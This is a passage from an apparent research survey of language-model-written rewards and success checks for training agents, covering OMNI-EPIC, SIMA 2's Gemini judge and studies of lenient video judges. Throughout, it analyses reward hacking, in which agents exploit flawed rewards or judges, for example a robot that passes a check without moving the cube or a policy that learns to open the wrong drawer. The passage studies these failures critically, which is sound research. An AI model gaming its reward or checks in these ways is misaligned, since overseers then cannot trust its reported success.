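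An agent trained on this program succeeded 29 per cent of the time in its trial run. Claude Haiku replaced the reward for holding the key with one for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67 per cent. A second revision increased the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and added bonuses for exploring, and success reached 78 per cent. The last revision dropped the exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

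### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping adds guidance without any risk of flooding. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not have its mathematical form. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the additional reward

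F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the additional reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Klassen (2016) illustrates the difference with a row of states leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1 each time. An agent that repeats this forever collects more than the 100 for finishing. If the designer instead gives each state a potential 3 higher than the one before it, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. Going forward and back now gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

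Researchers made this mistake in a 1998 experiment cited in the slides. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99, that holding the key in DoorKey has a potential of 0.2, and that everything else has a potential of 0. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Every further step with the key gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002. At the end of the episode the potential returns to 0, which gives −0.2. After discounting, these rewards cancel out exactly. The agent gets an early signal that the key is useful, but the potential adds nothing to its return over the whole episode. A program that gives a reward of 0.01 for each step with the key cannot have this property, and neither can one that rewards each step forward.

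The proof uses the same cancellation. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. With the additional reward, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

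The guarantee has attracted renewed interest because it holds even for a poorly chosen potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let a model that judges images influence the potential. If the potential is wrong or changes during training, it can slow learning or misdirect exploration, but it does not change the optimal policies as long as it is zero whenever an episode ends. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which derives a potential from a language model, argues that every system using such feedback should either adopt this form or justify not doing so, and notes that Eureka and Text2Reward lack the guarantee. The programs in Wang and colleagues' experiments also lack it. Letting an agent earn a bonus only once limits the damage but may still change which route is best.

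Another limit of the guarantee is that it protects the original reward even if that reward is flawed. Adding a potential to the score in CoastRunners would still leave the boat circling in the lagoon, because circling was the best way to earn the original score. DoorKey's original reward is sound, since the agent earns it only by reaching the goal. When a language model invents a goal and states it in a sentence, there is no original reward to protect until a person or a model writes one.

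### How much of the gain came from the diagnosis

The refined version differed from one-shot code in several ways, so the rise from 58.3 to 97.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 does not by itself show that diagnosing a faulty reward works. Wang and colleagues ran unusually thorough controls to separate the effects of these differences.

Longer training did not explain the advantage of refinement. Agents with one-shot code still succeeded only 57.9 per cent of the time after 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement could use including its trial runs. Asking the model to improve the code was also not enough when it received only the success rate and average reward. Success was then 68.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor.

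The refinement prompt also contained a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid, such as giving a bonus at every step. With this list but without the automatic diagnosis, the success rate was 87.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7 per cent on KeyCorridor. The full method achieved 97.6 and 86.7 per cent, but with ten runs each these differences could easily be due to chance. Much of the gain therefore came from general advice that the model could have received before it wrote any code.

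To test this, Wang and colleagues also put the advice and a complete description of the interface into the one-shot prompt, then compared the resulting programs with refined versions of them. They used three language models, again with ten runs each.

| Model | Task | One-shot code with advice | Refined code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
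| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Refinement may still help, because ten runs were too few to detect an effect that appears only when the first program is bad. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, four runs improved and six stayed the same. By chance, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, and the correction multiplies that probability by six, to 0.75.

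KeyCorridor also shows how unstable such results can be. Refined code from Haiku had an 86.7 per cent success rate in the main experiment, 71 per cent when the researchers repeated it with three runs and 55.2 per cent with five. The rate was 46.5 per cent with the fuller prompt. Taken alone, the main experiment would suggest that a language model can easily outperform a human designer on this task.

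Choosing among several programs worked nearly as well as repairing one. The researchers had Haiku write three programs independently, gave each a trial run and kept the best, which gave a success rate of 92.3 per cent on DoorKey-8×8. If 58 per cent of programs work and the others fail, at least one of three will work about 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.42³), which is close to the observed rate. In another control, Haiku wrote two programs, and the researchers kept the better one and asked for two revisions without diagnosis. This small-scale imitation of Eureka averaged higher than diagnosis on both tasks (98.4 against 94.6 per cent and 61.7 against 46.5 per cent), although these differences may also be due to chance.

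### False alarms

The warning about reward hacking was also unreliable. In a small test with three runs per condition, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers switched the warning off. Three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but real progress can trigger the warning. Suppose a program gives a reward of 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door. An agent that has learned to get through the door but not yet to find the goal gets 1.0 and never succeeds. The rule flags this as hacking, as it would flag an agent walking in circles, and the language model may then remove bonuses that were working.

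The rule failed completely on two tasks in which simulated robots have to run or hop forward. These tasks measure how well the robot moves and have no threshold for success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero throughout, even though the average reward was around 2,000. The system therefore warned of reward hacking after every trial run, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

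Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks with one that checks whether the reward is falling or flat during training. The false alarms stopped, but the results did not clearly improve. On the hopping task, more training would have helped more than a better reward. An agent trained with the simulator's own reward, for as many episodes as the original refinement method used in total, scored 882, while that method scored 525. The new rule did no better, at 472, though its final agents had trained for fewer episodes.

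A rule for detecting reward hacking has to compare the reward with an independent measure of success. MiniGrid provides one because its designers defined what counts as reaching the goal, and the benchmarks in Eureka provide task scores for the same reason. A goal that a language model has just invented has no such measure unless the model also writes the code for the environment and the success check.

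## A system that writes its own tasks, worlds and success checks

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the goal, the simulated world, the reward and the success check. People supply three starting task descriptions, some sample programs, a physics simulator and a robot. In most experiments the robot was a simulated R2D2, which can drive forwards and backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. It can push objects but cannot pick them up.

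### One task through the loop

One of the three starting tasks is to cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps. In one run, the system soon added a bridge without gaps whose five segments move up and down. Task 4 combined the two ideas, and it went through these steps:

1. **Archive.** The archive holds the description and program of every task attempted so far, marked as learned or failed. The system picks a task at random and retrieves similar ones, five learned and five failed.
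2. **Goal generator.** Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. Here it proposed a bridge of six moving segments with one-metre gaps between them.
3. **Code.** Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a program that builds the world, computes the reward and decides when an episode ends. The same program contains the success check. If it crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
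4. **Filter.** GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the system discards it.
5. **Training.** The robot practises for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from the policy for the most similar task already learned, which here was the moving bridge without gaps.
6. **Success check.** If the robot passes, the task enters the archive as learned. If it fails, a model can revise the program once, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. A task that still fails enters the archive as failed.

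The robot passed task 4. Its reward was one point for every step spent above the level of the platforms, minus one for every step below it, plus its speed towards the far platform. A robot standing still at the start would also earn the points for staying above that level, a mild form of reward flooding, but it would earn more by crossing without falling.

The success check has a different flaw. The description only requires the robot to reach the far platform, which is three metres square, but the check requires it to be within 0.25 metres of the centre. The code mistakenly halves the platform's thickness instead of its length, so a robot standing near the edge would fail.

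The world also has a small error. Six three-metre segments and five one-metre gaps take up 23 metres, but the platforms are only 22 metres apart, so the last segment moves up and down through the edge of the far platform. The robot learned to cross despite both mistakes, and neither caused an error message that would have prompted a correction.

### Why a model decides what is interesting

The filter comes from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system designed to keep agents from practising tasks that are learnable but pointless. Choosing tasks by learning progress does not prevent this, because an agent can keep improving at each slightly different arrangement of cutlery and never move on.

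Researchers had tried to solve this problem with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents gamed them. An agent rewarded for novelty may produce many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They replaced the formula with a language model, reasoning that it has learned from the large amount of text people write about what interests and bores them.

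One test used a version of the game Crafter in which the agent didn't need to survive. The tasks included 15 from the game itself, which were treated as interesting, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were too hard for the agent. GPT-3 was given the agent's performance on various tasks and predicted which others people would find interesting. The system weighted tasks by learning progress, then multiplied the weight of those GPT-3 predicted to be boring by 0.001. If learning progress were equal on the interesting and boring tasks, the interesting ones would get 14 per cent of the practice without this filter and over 99 per cent with a perfect one. Agents trained with the filter did better than agents that used learning progress alone or chose tasks at random.

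This replaces one proxy with another, because the model's rating now stands in for human interest. The Crafter test was also easy, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones differed from them only by a number.

The new proxy is probably safer mainly because less optimisation is directed at it. The older agents trained to raise a novelty score. In OMNI-EPIC, Claude proposes a task and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it, but no part of the system trains to win GPT-4o's approval. If someone trained the goal generator on that approval, I would expect the old problem to return as descriptions that merely sound original.

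The filter is also lenient. Its prompt counts a task as interesting if it meets any one of several criteria, such as being novel, surprising, useful or fun to watch. In the run that produced task 4, the filter rejected one of 23 tasks. The prompt also includes no check that the program matches the description.

### What the runs measured

To show how varied the tasks could become, Faldor and colleagues first generated 200 tasks without training any robots, treating every task as a success. None of the starting tasks had moving objects, but many of the new ones did, including platforms and goals. The researchers placed each task on a two-dimensional map according to its embedding and counted how many grid cells the tasks filled. OMNI-EPIC's tasks filled significantly more cells than those from versions without the archive or the interest filter. This count is the kind of hand-written diversity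 measure that OMNI's designers distrust, though nothing was optimising for it here.

The run shows that the models can describe many different tasks, but not that a robot could do them. In one task, the robot has to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting each in the right bin. The robot, R2D2, cannot pick anything up, and the program builds the bins as solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. The success check counts a piece as delivered if the robot has touched it and it then touches the right block. The task as coded is therefore to push the pieces against three blocks and return to the start.

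Faldor and colleagues then carried out five shorter runs with training. In the run with task 4, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6. A median of 63.2 per cent of tasks succeeded when robots reused earlier policies, compared with 36.8 per cent when every robot started from scratch, although the 95 per cent intervals overlap (42.1 to 69.5 and 31.6 to 53.7).

The archive's record of successes and failures also seemed to matter. Robots learned only 7 tasks when the goal generator's input left out failed tasks, and 5 when it included random examples instead of similar ones. When the researchers removed the instruction to propose learnable tasks, robots learned none. The comparisons show one run each, so the exact differences mean little.

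All these results rely on success checks that the system wrote itself. The researchers' main measure of progress also relies on a model's judgment, because it counts only the solved tasks that a model rates as interesting. Every task that OMNI-EPIC's robots solved was rated interesting, as expected, since the filter had already removed the tasks that GPT-4o rated as uninteresting.

### What 72.7 per cent agreement means

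The independent evidence is a study in which 50 people watched videos of robots attempting tasks and used the task descriptions to judge whether the robots had succeeded. Their answers matched the success check 72.7 per cent of the time. LMA3's judge matched human judgements in 91 of 100 cases, but LMA3's goals were much simpler.

Faldor and colleagues do not report how many videos people judged, or how many disagreements were false positives rather than false negatives. That split can greatly change how many accepted tasks were genuine successes. Suppose people had judged the 22 trained tasks from the run above and disagreed with the check on six of them, which would also give 72.7 per cent agreement. All 16 accepted tasks would be genuine successes if the six were all false negatives, but only 10 would be if they were all false positives.

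Two judges who each passed 16 out of 22 attempts at random would agree about 60 per cent of the time by chance. Some disagreements may have been the participants' mistakes, since they spent less than a minute on each answer and a video may not show clearly whether a robot touched something. Even so, the observed agreement gives little reason to trust an individual entry in the archive.

### Whether the success check is harder to hack

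Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less open to reward hacking than the reward because the check does not affect how the robot learns. This is partly right, since training adjusts the robot's policy to raise the reward and does not favor behavior that exploits a flaw found only in the check.

The argument assumes that the two have different flaws. But the same model writes both in the same program, and the published code contains several checks looser than the descriptions.

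| Task | What the description requires | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dodge balls for 60 seconds | The robot has dodged them for 16 seconds |
| 19 | Push a cube into a target zone | The robot is in the zone |
| 23 | Knock down a tower until no blocks are stacked | The highest and lowest blocks differ by at most one block's height |
| 25 | Push a box to a wall, climb on it and jump onto the wall | The robot is touching the wall |

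In task 23, some blocks could still be stacked two high when the check passes. In task 19, the reward contains the same mistake as the check. The code has a variable for the cube's distance from the zone but sets it to the robot's distance. The robot earns reward for driving towards the zone and five extra points for every step it spends there, so training teaches it to pass the check without moving the cube. The program for task 18, an almost identical task, measures the cube's distance correctly.

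Task 25 has a similar problem. The reward is 10 points each time the robot touches the wall after a step without contact, so a robot could collect points repeatedly by tapping the wall, much as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling its targets. The first tap would also pass the success check. These flaws are visible in the code, whether or not a robot exploited them. Keeping the check out of training doesn't protect against a mistake that the check and the reward share.

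The success check also influences training indirectly. When a robot fails, a model can revise the reward, and the system keeps the new version if the robot then passes. Eureka searched for rewards in the same way, with up to 400 programs per task. OMNI-EPIC tries at most two, so it selects much less strongly for passing the check. However, the check is part of the program being revised, so a revision could make the check easier to pass.

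Even without revision, the archive selects for loose checks. As with LMA3's judge, the problem is worst when real successes are rare. If one check in ten passes every attempt, the other checks make no mistakes, and the robot can do one task in ten, then nearly half of the tasks marked as learned will be ones it can't do.

### How one false success would spread

Suppose that in task 19 the robot passes the success check by driving into the target zone without pushing the cube there. The archive now contains a program, a policy and a false record that the robot has learned to push a cube into a zone.

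The goal generator may read this record and propose a harder task, such as pushing two cubes past some obstacles. Because the new task is similar, its robot starts from the policy that ignores cubes. If the new check is sound, the robot will probably fail, and the archive will record pushing two cubes as too hard. The error then stops spreading, but it has wasted training and may make the generator less likely to propose other pushing tasks. If the new check repeats the mistake, the robot passes again. The generator could then describe harder and harder tasks while the robots only learn to drive into zones.

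The interest filter could make the mistake hard to correct. If the generator proposed a sound version of the original task, GPT-4o might reject it as a repeat of the nearly identical one in the archive. LMA3's memory had a similar weakness, because a short false success could keep out a longer real one.

In task 7, the robot also has to get a ball across the bridge, and the published program repeats both mistakes from task 4. The overlapping segment almost certainly came from task 4, because all the bridge's dimensions are the same. The 0.25-metre test may instead have come from a sample program that the model saw both times.

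False failures can also affect later tasks. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later tasks with platforms no longer involved pushing objects across them. Faldor and colleagues present this as successful adaptation, which it is if the task was too hard. But they also found that robots had failed some tasks because the reward was unsuitable or the world was set up wrongly. In one program for kicking a ball into a moving goal, the episode ends as soon as the ball drifts to one side of the centre line, because the code treats the middle of the field as its corner. The generator would wrongly learn from such a failure that kicking a ball into a moving goal is too difficult.

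Each task has its own robot policy, so a false success affects only the tasks that build on it. Training a single agent on the whole archive, which the researchers suggest as a next step, would feed every faulty reward into the same policy. To measure how far errors spread, researchers would need people to label the successes in an archive and then trace the later tasks that relied on the false ones, since an overall agreement rate doesn't measure this spread.

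### Judging by video

A program can only test what it can compute from the simulator's data, such as positions and contacts, so it cannot easily check whether a robot has built a castle or arranged boxes to look like an elephant. Faldor and colleagues therefore tried vision-language models as judges. They gave the model one image per second of the attempt, the task description and the code. They instructed it to describe the images before giving a verdict, and to answer "failed" if unsure. In preliminary tests the models were not accurate enough, so the researchers used code instead, but they expected vision models to improve quickly.

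Newer models are better at judging whether an attempt succeeded, but they still make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public collections. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o, from the same year as OMNI-EPIC, scored 0.69, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The test did not include the leading labs' largest current models, which might do better.

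The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best model's score by about two points. For an archive like OMNI-EPIC's, a bias towards success is more harmful than a bias towards failure, because the system builds on whatever passes.

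Specialised training did not help either. RoboReward's larger model scored only 0.62 here, though it had given steadier scores than most general models in the tests by Jeung and colleagues. A judge can be consistent when a goal is reworded and still do poorly on robots and tasks unlike those it was trained on.

Vision is still attractive where nobody can program the world. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes OMNI-EPIC's dependence on such programming as a limitation. In its own method, multimodal models watch the agents' behaviour to guide what the agents train on next.

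### Letting the game check success

Two of OMNI-EPIC's researchers later restricted the goals instead. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduced DiCode, which trains an agent to play Craftax, a more complex game based on Crafter. A language model writes new levels as code. It can change the landscape, the agent's equipment and even the rules of combat, but it has to build each goal from achievements that the game already recognises. The model therefore doesn't have to write a test for each part of the goal.

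The reward also stays close to the game's own. Early in the game, an agent can easily collect the usual rewards for eating or gathering resources, so without a further incentive it ignores the level's goal. This distorts the curriculum as well as the agent's behaviour, because the language model cannot distinguish a level that is too hard from one whose goal the agent is ignoring. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal,

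B = max(d, 2R),

where R is the agent's average return in the ordinary game during the previous training cycle and d is a fixed minimum. If the agent normally earns 20, the bonus is at least 40, so small rewards are less likely to distract it. Reaching the goal also ends the episode.

DiCode favours levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Like learning progress, this measure depends on accurate success rates, so an agent that ignores goals would distort the choice of levels.

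An achievement earned in a generated level can still show less skill than its name suggests. If the code weakens a monster or gives the agent a better sword, the achievement is easier to earn than in the ordinary game. Mitsides and colleagues always spend 20 per cent of training on the unmodified game, and they give the language model the agent's results there when it designs new levels. Easy successes in generated levels would not by themselves raise those results.

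DiCode's average return in Craftax was 17 per cent higher than that of the strongest competing method, and its agent sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. Because the game measured these gains, they are better evidence of skill than the number of tasks in OMNI-EPIC's archive. However, DiCode's range of goals is narrower. It can set any combination of Craftax achievements as a goal, but not a task such as building something that looks like an elephant.

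## A game-playing agent taught and scored by Gemini

DiCode could rely on Craftax to check success because software can read the game's record of achievements. Commercial video games rarely expose such data, so anyone training an agent in them usually has to judge success from the screen. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games. In its self-improvement experiments, Google's Gemini models both set the agent's tasks and scored its attempts.

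### Task setter, agent and judge

SIMA 2 is itself a small Gemini model, which the researchers fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing games. It sees the picture on the screen and produces keystrokes, mouse movements and text. Self-improvement then works as follows:

1. A Gemini model, the *task setter*, gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from the current scene.
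2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, and unnecessary actions cost points. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The video and its score join a collection of attempts, on which the researchers train the next version of the agent.

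The SIMA Team does not say how it uses the scores in training, for example whether it discards low-scoring attempts or only gives them less weight.

The task setter can also use the agent's past scores to concentrate on weak skills, which gives the judge a second influence on training. If the judge is too lenient about a skill, the agent will seem good at it, and the task setter may stop assigning it.

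### What "universal reward function" means

The SIMA Team calls this use of Gemini a *universal reward function*, meaning one that provides a reward for any possible task. A single function R(v, g) takes any video v and any goal sentence g and returns a score. By contrast, goal-conditioned learning needs a separate reward function R_g for each goal g, and OMNI-EPIC had to write a new success check for every task.

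The term describes what the function accepts rather than how often it is right, so a function that gave every video a score of 50 would be just as universal. The judge also has only the video to work from. It may be able to tell whether a player has picked some berries, but not whether a village has enough food for the winter if the camera never shows the stores.

The researchers used a small set of recordings to adjust the rubric's prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts. As with Motif's comparisons, such preferences show which attempt is better but not whether either is good. For example, an agent might fail twice to put out a campfire, stopping beside the fire the first time and wandering off the second. A judge that scores these attempts 60 and 30 and a judge that scores them 40 and 10 both agree with people who prefer the first attempt, but with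 a success threshold of 50, the judge that gives a 60 counts a failure as a success. The SIMA Team had also collected yes-or-no ratings of success from people, which would have been a better basis for the threshold.

A model used as a judge can rank things well and still score them too generously. In *WMEval* (2026), a vision-language model and three people scored virtual worlds, most of them generated by AI. The two rankings were almost the same, but the model's scores were higher, especially for the weaker worlds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model gave one generator 0.78 and people gave it 0.52, while a reference world built in an ordinary game engine got 0.92 from the model and 0.90 from people. With a pass mark of 0.7, that generator would have passed on the model's score but failed on the people's.

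### Scores in an unfamiliar game

ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 had never trained on it. The first experiment used a fixed set of tasks instead of the task setter, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter or opening the menu of the workshop hut. For comparison, the researchers recorded people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

At first the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of training it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than the experienced players'. It had learned to find unfamiliar objects, such as a rain collector, and to put out a campfire.

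The agent passed every task, but the results give only one score per task. If that score is an average, some attempts may still have failed. An agent that scored 90 on half of its attempts and 20 on the other half would average 55. The agent had also trained on these tasks, so the results do not show how well it would do on others.

The larger problem is that the same judge supplied both the training signal and the scores. Higher scores after training cannot by themselves rule out gaming, because training also raised the score of the boat in CoastRunners, which was gaming its reward. The published results need sorting by who or what scored them.

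| Result | Scored by | Same judge as in training? |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 does better in ASKA than its predecessor, before any self-improvement | Programmed checks of the screen | No |
| The agent passes all the fixed ASKA tasks and averages more than experienced players | Gemini | Yes |
| The agent gets further through ASKA's technology tree | The game's own rules | No |
| The agent improves in worlds generated by Genie 3 | Gemini | Yes |

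The programmed checks in the first row mainly look for text that the game displays. On some tasks, the researchers required the text to stay on screen for several seconds so that an agent could not pass by briefly opening the right menu. Human beginners succeeded at their first attempt on only about 32 per cent of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team reports no results for the self-improved agent on these checks, which would have shown how much of its improvement was real, at least on tasks with a visible message. The team also reports no error rate for the Gemini judge, either before or after training.

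### Building a shelter

In the second ASKA experiment, the task setter chose what SIMA 2 would practise and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance. SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter assigned more practice.

The researchers tested the resulting agent by giving it step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to collect and build. It got much further than SIMA 2 had before self-improvement, and built a shelter within an hour. This progress is better evidence of skill than the scores because it doesn't depend on the video judge being right. To build a shelter, an agent has to gather the materials and use the menus correctly.

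The people giving the instructions in this test could have helped one agent more than another, perhaps without meaning to, and the SIMA Team does not say how many times it repeated the test. The agent that built the shelter had also trained on tasks from the task setter as well as the fixed set, so its progress supports the claim that Gemini's scores can teach real skills but does not confirm that the agent from the first experiment played better than experienced people.

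### From city streets to natural landscapes

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates a world as the player moves through it. The SIMA Team trained the agent in urban scenes from Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. They tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

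The test scenes make it unlikely that the agent had only memorised particular places. They don't rule out gaming, because the same judge scored them, and a habit it overrates could carry over to new scenes. If the judge gave high scores for walking straight towards any brightly coloured object, an agent that learned to do this in a sweet shop would also score well in a scene with mushrooms. A generated world also has no game rules that determine whether the agent succeeded, so an independent check would need people to watch the videos.

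Google DeepMind has since announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Better worlds would allow more varied tasks, but someone or something would still have to judge success. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) still describe SIMA 2 as the current agent and give no new self-improvement results. They plan research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which plans can take months to pay off. A judge scoring a short video of each attempt would have no evidence of how such a plan turned out.

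### How often video judges are wrong

Without an error rate for SIMA 2's judge, the best guide is how other video judges perform. In a test for *PlaySuite* (2026), six people rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale, and pairs of them agreed to within one level 93 per cent of the time. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed with individual people 90 per cent of the time by the same measure, while a larger one, Gemma-4-31B, agreed only 77 per cent of the time. This measure is generous when a single threshold separates success from failure, because two ratings one level apart can fall on opposite sides of it.

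*SWE-Game* (2026) compared a video judge with programmed checks on 1,200 statements about what worked in AI-written games. Balanced accuracy was about 78 per cent for the video judge and 93 per cent for the programmed checks. The judge missed about a quarter of the defects, while the checks missed about 6 per cent.

Judges of robot videos vary even more. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey AI-written programs for robots and other machines in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. They find that, in studies that report the direction of judges' errors, the judges tend to be too lenient. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026) is an exception. It gives a verdict and a score from 0 to 100, much like SIMA 2's judge. The table shows the errors of three judges, one of them with two prompts.

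| Judge | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Observer in RoboTwin 2.0, a robot simulator | 60% | not given |
| *OSCAR* | 10% | 34% |
| Can-placing task, general prompt | 26% | not given |
| Can-placing task, tuned prompt | 0% | 31% |

The last two rows come from a study that Li and colleagues cite. Tuning the judge's prompt on three demonstrations removed the false positives on that task's recordings, but the judge then rejected nearly a third of the real successes. Calibration on a few examples can also fail on later attempts. In another study from the survey, a coding agent used 16 attempts to calibrate its own check for object placement. The check later reported success 699 times, and 91 per cent of those reports were wrong.

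Training a judge for its setting can help a lot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports that a trained judge reached 95.2 per cent balanced accuracy on new recordings of a robot model it had seen in training. But on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the judge separated successes from failures no better than the model Chen had trained it from.

SIMA 2's tasks may have been relatively easy to judge. Many involved walking to an object or opening a menu, and the models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested did best when success depended on visible movement. But the balanced accuracy of the best of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across collections of robot videos, so an error rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in another.

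### Better play or a better fit to the rubric

The agent could average a higher score than experienced players because it completes more tasks. It could also score higher by being more direct, since the rubric gives credit for directness and people may look around or take detours. Suppose the rubric gave 70 points for completing a task and up to 30 for directness. A person who completes 95 per cent of the tasks and averages 10 points for directness would score 0.95 × 70 + 10 = 76.5. An agent that completes 80 per cent and averages 28 points for directness would score 0.80 × 70 + 28 = 84, despite failing four times as often. Few people would call this better play, even though the judge has made no mistake. A third possibility is that the agent has learned to fail in ways that the judge wrongly scores as success, such as stopping at a building that resembles the right one.

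To distinguish these cases, people could watch videos of human players and of the agent at several stages of training, without knowing who was playing, and mark completion and directness separately. If the agent had become the better player, these marks would also show it completing more tasks than the experienced players. If it had only learned to suit the rubric, it would beat them on directness alone. If it was gaming the judge, attempts that people marked as failures but the judge scored above 50 would become more common during training.

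The judge's false positives have to be counted as a share of all attempts, not just of failed ones. Li and colleagues describe a robot controller that improved using only successes confirmed by the simulator, without learning from the video judge. Its success rate rose from 67 to 97 per cent. The judge then wrongly passed 50 per cent of a common kind of failure, up from 31 per cent, because the remaining failures were harder to see. But these false positives fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts.

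Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, ran a similar test on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained some policies on scores from Robometer, a model that judges robot videos, and others on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. They measured the robot's behavior without using Robometer, and also tried the policies on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer and the percentage in which it failed by opening the wrong one.

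| Training reward | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training on Robometer's scores made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. The success rate alone would not have revealed the second change. Similarly, SIMA 2's progress through the technology tree shows that the agent gained skill, but it does not rule out that the agent also learned to game the judge.

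Robometer's overall accuracy hid the problem too. A randomly chosen success from the starting policy outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from where it started. The best policy under that penalty changes the probability p₀ of each attempt τ to

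p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β),

where r(τ) is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which means that the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score of its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to about 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to about 23 per cent. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the average attempt, which is easy while most attempts achieve nothing.

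This gives researchers a check they can run before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the results and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check's prediction was correct in all nine experiments in *CriticHack*, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In one experiment, the rate at which a robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

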